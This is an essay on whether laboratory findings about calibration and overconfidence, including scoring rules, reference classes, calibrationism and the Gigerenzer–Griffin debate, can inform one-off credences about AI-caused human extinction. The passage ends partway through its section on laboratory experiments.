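# Do findings about calibration apply to one-off questions about human extinction?

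## What calibration is, and what might carry over to questions about extinction

Calibration is how closely the probabilities people assign to a set of claims match how often those claims prove true. When well-calibrated people say 80%, they are right about 80% of the time. Psychologists have measured calibration for decades, mostly with general-knowledge questions whose answers they could look up, and have usually found people overconfident. That finding may not carry over to much larger questions, including whether AI will cause human extinction, which has no answer yet.

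People hold very different credences on that question (a credence is a degree of belief, stated as a probability between 0 and 1). A 2023 survey asked AI researchers how likely they thought it was that advances in AI would wipe out humanity or disempower it just as permanently and severely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the 1,321 answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard answered nearly the same question before the event with a median in the 40–60% band, though the audience was self-selected.

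Named individuals disagree just as widely. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who gives no number but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI says 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. Some of this spread comes from wording. "Doom" can mean literal extinction or the loss of human control, and some people attach a date or a condition while others don't. But the 1,321 researchers all answered the same question, so wording can't account for the whole spread.

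With numbers like these, somebody must be badly wrong, and each side suspects the other of overconfidence. The forum post *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident* argues that anyone who puts the chance of doom in the next fifty years or so above 50% is overconfident, because the system is too complex and the argument for doom has too many links that could fail. A reply argues that any plan for humanity's survival also has many parts that could fail, so a credence above 50% in survival looks overconfident too.

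Neither writer appeals to a measurement, but the calibration literature seems to offer one. People who call themselves 99% sure of a trivia answer are wrong far more than 1% of the time. The argument is that the future of AI is harder than trivia, so people with bold views about it should be less sure, whether they put the risk at one in a million or at 99%. Whether this argument works depends on what the experiments measured.

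### Calibration, discrimination and scores

Suppose someone answers 100 two-choice questions and says how likely each of their answers is to be right. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Stated probability | Judgments | Proved true | Share true | Mean Brier score | Mean logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 75% | 20 | 13 | 65% | 0.238 | 0.672 |
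| 90% | 40 | 30 | 75% | 0.210 | 0.655 |
| 99% | 20 | 17 | 85% | 0.147 | 0.699 |
| All (mean 82.8%) | 100 | 71 | 71% | 0.211 | 0.675 |

A calibration curve plots the fourth column against the first. If this person were perfectly calibrated, every point would lie on the diagonal. Instead, every point lies below it, and the gap is wider at high confidence. It is 5 percentage points at the lowest confidence level, 15 at 90%, and 14 at 99%. This person is overconfident, meaning that their confidence exceeds their accuracy, since overall they are 82.8% confident but right 71% of the time.

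Besides being calibrated, judgments can show discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to things that happen, or prove true, than to things that do not. A person who knew only that they get 71% of such questions right could say "71%" every time and be perfectly calibrated, but they would show no discrimination, and we could not tell which of their answers to trust. The person in the table shows some, since their 99% answers are right more often than their 60% ones.

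Scoring rules measure both qualities at once. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), averaged over the judgments. Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The table reverses its sign, so lower is again better and always saying 50% scores 0.693.

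Both rules are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating their true credence. If the true credence is *q* and the stated one is *p*, the expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*². Its slope with respect to *p* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected penalty is smallest at *p* = *q* and rises as *p* moves away from *q* in either direction. The expected logarithmic penalty, −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), is also smallest at *p* = *q*.

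In the table, the person's overconfidence cancels the benefit of discrimination. The person scores 0.211, slightly worse than the 0.206 scored by the forecaster who says 71% every time. If the person had kept the same four groups but stated 55%, 65%, 75% and 85%, the score would have fallen to about 0.196.

The two rules differ most at extreme probabilities. This person's 99% group scores best under the Brier rule, but slightly worse than tossing a coin under the logarithmic rule. A false statement held at 99% gets a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier rule and 4.6 under the logarithmic rule. If the confidence rises to a million to one, the Brier penalty increases only to just under 1, while the logarithmic penalty triples to 13.8. This matters for extinction because most of the dispute is over probabilities that the Brier rule barely distinguishes, such as 1% and one in a million.

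### Three kinds of overconfidence

Psychologists have used the word "overconfidence" for three different errors. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates them using the example of a ten-question quiz. Overestimation is overrating one's own performance, as when a student thinks he got five questions right but got three. Overplacement is overrating one's performance relative to others, as when a student thinks she came top but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure one knows the truth. Researchers usually test for it by asking people for a range that they are 90% sure contains some number, such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the right figure less than half the time.

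These three errors do not reliably occur together. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks people overestimate their own scores but wrongly believe they did worse than others, while on easy tasks both errors reverse. Overprecision is the most persistent of the three. That people overrate their rank is therefore not evidence that they hold their beliefs about the world too firmly.

On a yes-or-no question, overestimation can't be distinguished from overprecision, because someone who is too sure that their answer is right both overestimates their performance and is too certain about the fact. Most experiments on overestimation have this problem because they ask for confidence item by item, and a single credence in AI-caused extinction has it too. Overplacement is a separate error, which occurs when someone decides that their own number deserves more weight than everyone else's.

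### The basic finding

The classic study of extreme confidence is *Knowing with Certainty*, by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein (1977). They asked volunteers general-knowledge questions in several formats. In one, the volunteer chose between two answers (for example, whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone) and then gave a probability from 50% to 100% that the choice was right. Confidence exceeded accuracy in every format. Roughly one in five of the answers that people called certain were wrong.

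A scale that stops at 100% leaves people little room to say how sure they are, so the three psychologists next asked for odds, with no upper limit. The volunteers saw pairs of causes of death, said which killed more people in the United States, and gave the odds that they were right. They were well calibrated at 3 to 1, where 71% of their answers were correct and the odds implied 75%. Beyond that point, accuracy rose far more slowly than the odds. Answers at 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time, at 1,000 to 1 about 81%, and at 10,000 to 1 about 87%. At a million to one or more, 90% were right, which would have justified odds of 9 to 1. When the questions tested general knowledge instead, about one in twenty of the million-to-one answers was still wrong. Explaining odds more fully beforehand did not eliminate the overconfidence, and people trusted their odds enough to stake money on them.

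The claim that nobody should be 99.99% sure of anything about AI rests on these numbers. They show that untrained people who give very large odds are wrong far more often than those odds imply, but not that large odds are always a mistake. Someone who gives a million to one against a particular lottery ticket winning can work out the odds from the number of tickets, whereas the volunteers had no comparable basis for their figures.

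People are also overconfident, though less so, at more ordinary levels of confidence. For *The UK public is overconfident*, Egan (2024) gave a representative sample of 2,024 British adults thirty true-or-false statements each. On average, they were 83% confident and 68% right, a gap of about 15 points, which is close to the usual size in earlier research. Individually, 81% were overconfident by at least 5 points, 16% came within 5 points of their accuracy, and 3% were underconfident.

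Results for single statements varied much more. On whether Will Smith won the 2022 Oscar for best actor, 54% were right, with an average confidence of 74%. On whether Benedict Arnold was a president of the United States, 88% were right, with an average confidence of only 78%. This is a small instance of the hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence is largest on hard sets of questions and shrinks or reverses on easy ones. The 15-point gap is therefore specific to these people and these statements, and it would have been different if Egan had picked other statements.

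### Three things that might carry over

A scored question is one whose answer became known, so that someone could grade a judgment about it. The target question is the one about AI and extinction. A finding from scored questions transfers if it also holds, at least in part, for the target question. Findings on calibration could transfer in three senses, and people who cite them seldom say which they mean.

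One is an average bias: people in general are too sure, so they are probably too sure here as well. To support this, we would need to know that people are overconfident on average in similar judgments, and that this overconfidence did not come from the experimenter's choice of questions. Even then, it would be unclear whether to raise or lower an estimate. Moore and Healy also cite studies in which people overestimate low-probability risks, such as their chance of dying in the coming year. If extinction by AI is a risk of that kind, the typical credence in it may be too high, and the correction is to lower it. If it resembles a hard trivia question, the correction is to move towards 50%, which means raising any credence below that.

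A ranking of people might also carry over. Even if the size of the bias changes from one sort of question to another, people who did well on scored questions may still do better than others on the target question. The forum post *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* relies on a similar assumption. It collects dramatic and seemingly overconfident past predictions by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent proponent of the case for AI doom, as a reason to defer less to his estimate of the risk.

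Groups of forecasters can also be ranked by calibration. Superforecasters are people selected for a top record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on questions that resolve within about a year, and Egan cites research in which their calibration was close to perfect over two years. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1%, and the median domain expert put it at 6%. If the ranking carries over to questions about extinction, we have more reason to trust the lower figure. Even a well-established average bias would not help us choose between the two. For that we need the same people's results on different kinds of question, and some evidence that those who do best on one kind also do best on the others.

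The last candidate is a correction or a trained skill. A correction is a rule read off a calibration curve. The person in the table was right 75% of the time when saying 90%, so they should say 75% instead. A trained skill is the same adjustment made by habit. The post *Overconfident Pessimism* claims that training in any domain seems to reduce overconfidence in general, because trainees feel how often they are wrong. The correction or skill could fail to transfer even if the average bias and the ranking both do, since people may be overconfident everywhere but by different amounts. Showing that it transfers would require an experiment in which people train on one kind of question and then do better on another.

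A correction applied mechanically can also raise low estimates of extinction risk, which its users may not want. By the table's curve, someone who gives AI-caused extinction a 90% chance should come down to 75%. But someone who gives it a 1% chance is 99% sure that it will not happen, and the same curve lowers 99% to 85%, which raises the credence in extinction from 1% to 15%. Anyone who recommends the first adjustment on these grounds needs a reason to reject the second. There may be one, perhaps that the 1% rests on better evidence than a trivia answer does, but it has to come from outside the calibration curve.

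None of the three may transfer. In that case, the laboratory results would be no reason to think the bold credences too bold, nor would people's good records on other questions be a reason to trust their credences about extinction. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* falls at the distrustful end of this range, arguing that forecasts of AI extinction are "far too unreliable to be useful" to governments.

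### How the target question differs

The target question is unlike a trivia item, or a forecast about next year's election, in at least five ways.

- It has no precedent. Humanity has never gone extinct, and no AI system has destroyed a comparable species, so there is no past frequency to start from.
- Its horizon is often decades. Some people speak of the next ten years, as the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger did in giving a figure above 10%, but the XPT asked about 2100 and the survey of AI researchers set no date at all.
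- It gives no feedback. Nobody has ever learned from the result of one extinction forecast how to make the next.
- If extinction happens, no one can score the forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock's method for holding forecasters to account was to pin a prediction down to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. For the death of all humans, Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, drily calls the waiting "not wholly satisfactory as a tactic".
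- People build their beliefs about it largely from argument. The mathematician Timothy Gowers describes doing so: Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, pictures a bottom layer of arguments that come to mind at once, a layer of standard rejoinders above it, then rejoinders to those, and says that until recently his own reasons for doubting the risk came from the bottom layer. A volunteer deciding whether absinthe is a liqueur does nothing of the kind.

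## Theory: when a track record says anything about a question unlike the others

Critics' main objection to extinction forecasts is the lack of precedent. They argue that nobody can work out a frequency without past cases, and that a forecaster's success on other questions can't substitute for that frequency. These claims need different answers because the first is about events and the second is about forecasters.

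### The reference-class argument

To estimate how likely a driver is to crash, an insurer looks up how often similar drivers have crashed. The set of similar cases is called the reference class. Any driver belongs to many reference classes, such as people of the same age, in the same city or with the same car. Crash rates differ between them, so the insurer has to choose which one to use.

For AI-caused extinction, the base rate depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class, and nothing about the event determines which class to use. The rate is zero if the class is technologies that people once feared would end the world, and well above zero if it is species that met a far more capable newcomer. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026), an essay against quoting probabilities of doom, adds a third candidate, an "unprecedented transition in the nature of intelligence", which has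 no past cases.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argued that this difficulty arises under every account of what probability means, not only for people who define it as a frequency. Before giving a probability to a one-off event, a person must decide what kind of event it is, and the number depends on that decision. Someone who takes probability to be personal credence might answer that credences need no reference class, since they only have to be consistent with one another. Cosmos Institute replies that a number held only to that standard cannot be wrong about the world, but only because it has no content about the world. Credences of 50% and 95% in doom, for example, can both be consistent with everything else their holders believe.

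The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the argument more carefully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They grant that no event has a single correct reference class, and that the trouble with extinction is "a matter of degree, not kind". They think a forecast's accuracy depends on how closely the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one. For a coin toss the resemblance is almost perfect. For car accidents, estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data chosen, which is acceptable to insurers. The resemblance is weaker for Greece's possible exit from the euro in 2015, because no country had left before, though Philip Tetlock suggested treating it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it far weaker still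 for AI-caused extinction. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes, but we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Lack of precedent alone doesn't rule out a reliable forecast, as their example of asteroids shows. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, yet scientists can estimate the chance that one will. They have observed thousands of small impacts, they can extrapolate from those to the frequency of large ones, and they know from physics roughly how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. AI lacks both the past cases and the theory to connect them to extinction. Still, if uniqueness comes in degrees, then unreliability presumably does too, and people can measure how quickly forecasts get worse as past cases become less similar.

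Another reply, which the blogger Scott Alexander makes in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), is that people give useful probabilities to one-off events all the time. Suppose Samotsvety, a team of top forecasters, puts the chance that Joe Biden will be impeached at 17%. There is no set of Biden presidencies to sample from, but 17% has properties that 38% would lack. Events that the team puts at 17% happen about 17% of the time. Prediction markets and other good forecasters arrive at similar figures, and the estimate changes sensibly with the news. An oil trader who relied on the team's figures would do better in the long run than one who picked numbers at random. Alexander suggests that anyone who objects to calling this a probability can call it a "shmrobability" and treat it the same way.

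Alexander then gives a 20% chance that AI destroys all humans before 2100, while granting that people should hold such figures more lightly. The argument is weaker here because nobody can check whether extinction forecasts of 20% come true 20% of the time, good forecasters do not converge on a figure, and no trader can find out whether relying on one is profitable in the long run. The impeachment case shows that a one-off event can have a useful probability, but it does not show that human extinction has one. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that one-off events can have useful probabilities, but they object that the actual estimates of extinction risk lack support.

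A forecaster might offer a good track record as support for a forecast about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor object by imagining a forecaster who has predicted elections very accurately and then announces, without any evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. Nobody would take the announcement seriously. They conclude that we do not expect skill at predicting elections to generalise to something so different, and that the same holds for forecasts about AI and extinction.

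However, we would be right to ignore the forecaster's announcement of an alien landing even if the skill did generalise. Suppose the forecaster answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, whichever answer is right, and remains just as accurate about aliens, and that the chance of a landing in any one year is one in a million. In a billion such years there would be 1,000 landings, and the forecaster would announce 900 of them. The forecaster would also get 10% of the years without a landing wrong, which adds about 100 million false announcements. An announcement would therefore be right about nine times in a million. The share of announcements that come true doesn't carry over from other questions, because it depends on how rare the events are as well as on skill. Everyone agrees that the starting probability of an alien landing is tiny, but people disagree about the starting probability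 of AI-caused extinction, so the intuition about aliens doesn't help there.

### Events and judgments

Calibration describes a class of judgments, such as everything that one person has put at 90%, whereas the frequency of past extinctions describes a class of events. The events being judged need not resemble one another. An election, a cup final and a company merger can all belong to the same class if the person was equally sure about each. A judgment about an unprecedented event can therefore be grouped with many earlier ones. For example, when a forecaster in 2015 gave Greece a 10% chance of leaving the euro, that judgment joined all the forecaster's other 10% claims, and anyone could see how often those came true.

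Cosmos Institute accepts this distinction and concludes that a forecaster's superb calibration on elections gives us no information about the same person's number for an unprecedented event. It reasons that calibration belongs to a forecaster's overall policy, not to any single estimate. A superforecaster's 17% for a ceasefire is useful because the same person gives 17% to hundreds of other things, about 17% of which happen. Levinstein, in *Accuracy Uncomposed*, likewise calls calibration a "perniciously global property", meaning that only a whole set of credences can have it.

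A track record can be informative about a new judgment if that judgment is enough like the old ones. Similarly, a table of accident rates does not determine any one driver's chance of crashing, but an insurer who ignored it would go out of business. Deciding which judgments are alike brings back the reference-class problem, because a single judgment also belongs to many classes. For example, the following invented record belongs to someone who puts the probability of AI-caused extinction at 90%.

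| Claims this person put at 90% | Scored judgments | Share true |
|---|---|---|
| On any subject | 400 | 78% |
| On technology | 60 | 80% |
| On AI | 12 | 67% |
| On AI, more than ten years ahead | 0 | unknown |

Classes further down the table are closer to the target question but have less data. The row on AI has eight right out of twelve, which is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from about 40% to 85%, so it hardly improves on the broader rows.

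People who defend extinction forecasts often argue that if AI progress keeps surprising someone, we should trust that person less when they call the risk negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that skill at predicting AI milestones is evidence of skill at predicting later ones. But extinction also depends on what very capable systems would do and how governments would respond, and a record of predicting benchmark results does not test anyone's views about those. Even for capabilities, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the field lacks resolved forecasts with which to check calibration. Their subject is when AI will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, which is much easier to observe than extinction risk.

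### Roush's rule for correcting a credence

In *Second Guessing* (2009), the philosopher Sherrilyn Roush works out how confident someone should be once they have settled on a class of judgments and know their record in it. Her example is a witness to a murder who is 95% sure that John did it, and who then learns that psychologists have found confident eyewitnesses to be wrong far more often than they expect. Roush argues that the witness should lower their confidence to the rate at which such judgments are right, even though the finding is not new evidence about the crime.

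To state the rule exactly, let *q* be the claim and P(*q*) the person's credence in it. Let PR stand for objective probability, which is how likely something is as a matter of fact, whatever anyone believes. The person's reliability at credence *n* is then

PR(*q* | P(*q*) = *n*) = *z*,

where the upright bar means "given that". When this person has credence *n* in *q*, the objective probability of *q* is *z*. The values of *z* for every *n* make up the person's calibration curve. The rule is

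P(*q* | P(*q*) = *n* and PR(*q* | P(*q*) = *n*) = *z*) = *z*.

In other words, if you have credence *n*, and you believe that your reliability at that credence is *z*, move to *z*.

The derivation starts with a person who believes "my credence is *n*" and "when my credence is *n*, the objective probability is *z*", and infers that the objective probability of *q* is *z*. The person then applies the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, under which your credence in something should equal what you take its objective probability to be. Someone who accepts both premises but stays at *n* violates the principle. People who learn that they have been underconfident should become more sure, so the rule does not always favour modesty.

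Roush recommends using the record for the most specific class of judgments that we have data on and whose features we have reason to think relevant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* point out that reliability varies with method, so the relevant features include how the person reached the judgment. A record built on recalling facts may not fit a conclusion that someone reached through a long argument. In the invented table, a person following Roush's advice would use the row on AI, which corrects 90% to 67%, or the row on technology if the AI row's twelve cases seem too few. Judgments about AI more than ten years ahead have no record, so there is no *z* for them, and the rule only works for someone who already has a *z*.

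Roush also uses this limit to explain when to stop second-guessing. After moving from 90% to 67%, the person might ask how reliable their corrected judgments are. Answering that takes a record of judgments corrected from 90% to 67%, which is an even smaller class. Roush suspects that in real life there is usually only enough data for about one correction. On a strict reading, there isn't enough data about extinction to make even one.

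The rule can also be read more loosely, so that it doesn't require a perfectly matching record. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt*, Roush grants that nobody could gather enough evidence in a lifetime to be certain of their own calibration curve, but argues that people can have credences about it. Someone who thinks their 90% claims about extinction are equally likely to deserve 67% or 80% confidence would then lower their confidence to the average, 73.5%. They would still need a way to get from records on other subjects to credences about their calibration on extinction.

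### Calibrationism and its critics

Roush's rule is close to a more general view called calibrationism. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, defines it as the view that your credence should equal your expected reliability, estimated without relying on the reasoning in question. In her example, a pilot calculates that there is enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Ground control then warns the pilot that lack of oxygen at this altitude impairs people's reasoning, and that they get such calculations right only half the time. According to calibrationism, the pilot should then be exactly 50% confident that there is enough fuel.

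The condition about independent reasoning is meant to rule out a cocky pilot's reply: "I did the calculation, there is enough fuel, and I judged that there was, so this must be one of the times when I got it right." A similar reply comes up in the dispute about AI. Someone hears that people with extreme forecasts are usually overconfident, rechecks the argument for doom (or for safety), finds it sound, and decides that the statistics apply only to other people. A calibrationist would not accept rechecking the same argument as a reason to dismiss the statistics.

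Schoenfield objects that calibrationists cannot satisfactorily say which claim should get the credence. One option is the claim the person in fact judged true. She argues that this makes rationality too easy, because people who reasonably expect to be reliable could then be confident in whatever they concluded, however badly they had read the evidence. In too many cases, nothing else would limit what they may believe.

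Sliwa and Horowitz (2015), in *Respecting All The Evidence*, defend the other option, which ties the credence to the claim that the evidence really supports. Suppose Anton and Ana have the same evidence. Anton reasons correctly to a conclusion and Ana reasons badly to its opposite. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. If each should calibrate to their own judgment, each ends up 60% sure of their own conclusion, and Ana is as rational as Anton. According to Sliwa and Horowitz, both should be 60% sure of Anton's conclusion. Schoenfield finds this version unmotivated, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds that Ana has no way to follow it, because she doesn't know that she misread the evidence. People who disagree about extinction are often in the same position, because they have read the same arguments and can't learn from a track record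 which of them read the arguments correctly.

Isaacs (2021), in *The Fallacy of Calibrationism*, argues that the view relies on the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of ignoring how likely a claim was before someone judged it. This mistake can greatly inflate a small credence. In experiments by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, people were right about 90% of the answers to which they gave million-to-one odds. If we applied that figure directly, someone who gave extinction one chance in a million would have to raise it to one in ten.

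But those volunteers were choosing between two answers, either of which was about as likely to be correct before they thought about it. Being right 90% of the time from an even start means that their extreme confidence was worth odds of 9 to 1 as evidence. Suppose that a confident denial of extinction is worth the same, and that the starting probability of extinction is 1 in 1,000. The odds against extinction rise from 999 to 1 to 8,991 to 1, which leaves a chance of about 1 in 9,000. If the starting probability is one half, the result is one in ten. (The calculation also assumes that the person did not already use the starting probability to reach the denial. Otherwise we count it twice.)

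A low starting probability can be a good reason to correct a credence of 90% downwards without correcting one of 1% upwards by the same curve. But anyone who gives that reason has to defend the low probability, and for that they need a class of events. Looking at judgments rather than events therefore doesn't remove the original problem.

### How much of a bias carries over

We may know how well calibrated someone was in several domains, none of which includes the target question. Statisticians face the same task when they have results from several hospitals and want to predict results at another. They often use a random-effects model, which treats the hospitals as different but related.

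Let a person's bias in a domain be their average confidence minus the share of their answers that were right, in percentage points. The model treats each domain's bias as a random draw from a distribution with mean *m* and spread *t*, where the spread is the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical draw falls from the mean. The mean is the person's general bias, and the spread is how much domains differ. For a new domain, the best prediction is *m*. The prediction's typical error is at least *t*, because the new domain is one more draw. If we have measured *k* domains precisely, our estimate of *m* has an error of its own, *t*/√*k*, and the typical error of the prediction is

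√(*t*² + *t*²/*k*) = *t*√(1 + 1/*k*).

Asking more questions in the old domains cannot bring this below *t*, and neither can adding more domains.

As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that someone has answered thousands of questions in each of five domains.

| Domain | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| History quizzes | 24 |
| Geography quizzes | 16 |
| Company results | 8 |
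| Elections | 2 |
| Weather | 0 |

Mean overconfidence across the five domains is 10 points, and the spread is also 10. Our prediction for a sixth domain would be 10 points of overconfidence, with a typical error of about 11. The 95% range for that prediction runs from 20 points of underconfidence to 40 points of overconfidence, partly because five domains are too few to estimate the spread precisely. With a hundred domains and the same mean and spread, we would know the general bias to within 2 points, but the range for a new domain would still run from 10 points of underconfidence to 30 points of overconfidence. If the spread across those hundred domains were only 2 points, the range would be 6 to 14 points of overconfidence.

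The record is still useful when the range is wide. With the five domains in the table, the chance that this person is overconfident at all in the sixth is about 79%. The best single correction also stays the same, so a claim at 90% should come down to 80% whether the spread is 2 points or 10. But a wider spread makes it easier for other evidence to outweigh the record. Suppose the person has direct evidence that they are underconfident by 10 points in the new domain, and this estimate has a typical error of 10 points. If domains differ by 10 points, the record and the direct estimate deserve equal weight and cancel out. If domains differ by only 2, the record gets 25 times the weight, and the predicted bias is still about 9 points of overconfidence.

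The same model applies to rankings of forecasters. If one forecaster beats another by 5 points on average, and that advantage varies between domains with a spread of 10 points, the better forecaster has about a 69% chance of winning in a new domain. With a spread of 2 points, the chance is over 99%. A ranking can therefore carry over to a new domain even when the size of the bias does not, as would happen if some domains made everyone more overconfident by similar amounts.

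Bias is hard to express in percentage points near the ends of the scale, since no one can correct 90% upwards by 20 points. Log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, are a better measure for extreme credences. On that scale, uncertainty about your bias matters even if the bias averages zero. Suppose someone puts a risk at 1 in 1,000, and the true odds for such claims vary between domains by a typical factor of about seven in either direction. The average true rate is then about 0.6%, six times the stated figure, because the domains where the person understates the risk raise the average more than the other domains lower it. By the same calculation, a stated 99.9% should fall to about 99.4%. People who are unsure how their track record transfers therefore have a reason to avoid extreme credences in both directions. However, they could learn the size of the spread only by measuring it, and a well-supported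 base rate could outweigh the adjustment.

### Why critics reject the model for extinction

All of this assumes what statisticians call exchangeability. Before seeing any results, we must have no reason to expect the bias in the new domain to be higher, lower or more variable than in the old ones, so shuffling the names of the domains would not change our expectations. Elections and company results may come close to meeting this condition.

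Critics of extinction forecasts deny that skill on other questions carries over to extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI-caused extinction is too unlike any event that people have forecast. According to the Cosmos Institute, superforecasters become calibrated by relying on short time horizons, a history of similar events, and some way to correct course. The extinction question lacks all three, unlike the domains where forecasts are usually scored, so we have a specific reason to expect calibration to differ on it.

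We can add the objection to the model by making a domain's bias *m* + *cx* plus its own random deviation, where *x* is 0 if people get feedback and 1 if they don't, and *c* is the effect of losing feedback. If people got feedback in every domain we measured, *x* was always 0, so the data fit any value of *c* equally well. Without other evidence about *c*, there is then no limit on the bias we could predict for a domain without feedback. This is the strongest reading of the claim that we can learn nothing about extinction forecasts from a record on elections.

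The objection counts against both sides, since it also removes a reason to trust the low figures of people with good records. Narayanan and Kapoor do not quite stick to it. After arguing that no record can show skill at estimating this risk, they add that if anyone's figures deserve weight, it should be those of forecasting experts rather than AI experts, because past research found that trained forecasters do better. That is a ranking from scored questions, and they are carrying it over to extinction. (They also suspect that the figures are too high because of who takes up forecasting, which is a separate argument.)

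Researchers can estimate a term like *c* from scored questions that share one of the target question's peculiarities. Some quizzes give no feedback, some forecasts looked decades ahead and can now be scored, and some, like the one about Greece and the euro, concerned things that had never happened. Researchers could use such questions to measure how much each peculiarity changes people's bias, or to test whether it changes who does best. Since no scored question combines all the peculiarities, anyone who applied the results to extinction would have to assume that the separate effects can be added together.

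## Laboratory experiments: how much overconfidence comes from the choice of questions

The usual argument against bold extinction forecasts starts from people's overconfidence on ordinary questions, such as the true-or-false statements in Egan's survey. If the 15-point gap in that survey comes from the way people think, we should expect a similar gap elsewhere, perhaps even on questions about extinction, but if it comes from Egan's choice of statements, it mostly reflects that quiz. Psychologists debated the cause through much of the 1990s, and their data suggest that the choice of questions explains most, but not all, of the gap in the standard experiments.

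### Cues and trick questions

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed that people judge the reliability of their own knowledge quite well, and that they look overconfident because experimenters give them unrepresentative questions. Their main example is the question of which of two German cities has more inhabitants. A few people remember both populations and answer with complete confidence. Everyone else has to rely on a cue, a fact that tends to go with size, such as whether a city has a football team in the Bundesliga, the top German league. Among pairs of large West German cities in which only one had a team, that city was larger 91% of the time.

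According to the theory, people look for the most reliable cue that separates the two cities, choose the answer it points to, and state a confidence equal to how often that cue has been right in their experience. If they find no such cue, they guess and say 50%. People who have learned how often each cue is right will be well calibrated on a random sample of cities. For example, they will be 91% confident in the answers they base on the football cue, and 91% of those answers will be right.

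People who write quizzes like surprising answers, so their questions are not a random sample. Gigerenzer and colleagues give the example of whether New York or Rome is farther north. Rome is, but almost everyone says New York, probably because its winters are much colder. For most pairs of cities, the one with colder winters is farther north, so people have good reason to be fairly confident. But a quiz writer is more likely to ask about New York and Rome than about Berlin and Rome, where the colder city is farther north.

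To test the theory, Gigerenzer and colleagues drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked 80 students about all 300 pairs. The same students answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first.

| Questions | Mean confidence | Share right | Overconfidence (points) | Share right when "100%" sure |
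|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random city pairs | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 | 90.8% |
| General knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 | 72.4% |

On the random pairs, the average gap disappeared because two errors cancelled out. Students were wrong on 9% of the answers they called certain, but their cautious answers were right more often than they expected. In a second experiment, with 97 other students, the gap was about 3 points for random city pairs and 15 for general knowledge. Warning students had much less effect than changing the questions. Half the students in the first experiment heard beforehand that people usually overestimate their knowledge, and they were no less confident than the rest.

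The students also had some idea of how well they were doing overall. After each block of 50 questions, they estimated how many they had got right. On general knowledge, where their confidence in individual answers was on average 14 points too high, they underestimated their score by only about one question. On the random city pairs they underestimated it by about nine, apparently because they expected the usual trick questions. In the second experiment, 67 of the 97 students said that some of the answers they had marked as 100% certain would prove wrong. Most explained afterwards that they had been certain of each answer and did not know which ones to change. Someone could likewise accept that confident predictions about technology often fail, and still be just as sure of their own prediction about AI.

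### Selection or difficulty

The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected that the two sets of questions also differed in difficulty. The students got 72% of the city pairs right but only 53% of the general-knowledge questions, and people are usually more overconfident on hard questions. Gigerenzer and colleagues had found the same overconfidence on 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones. This rules out the topic as the cause, but it doesn't show whether the cause was difficulty or trickiness, because they chose these 50 based on how often students got them wrong.

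Griffin and Tversky then asked people to compare pairs of American states. People were right 68% of the time about which state had more inhabitants, 51% about which had the higher voting rate, and 49% about which had the higher level of education. They were overconfident, even though nobody had picked the pairs to mislead them.

In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (2000), Juslin, Winman and Olsson tried to settle the matter by collecting results from many two-choice general-knowledge experiments. In 35 samples, the experimenters had drawn the questions at random from a defined population, such as all the countries in the world. In the other 95, they had chosen the questions some other way or not explained how.

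| | Selected questions | Random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Share right | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 9 | 1 |
| Overconfidence in hard samples, 65% right in both groups (points) | 10 | 5 |

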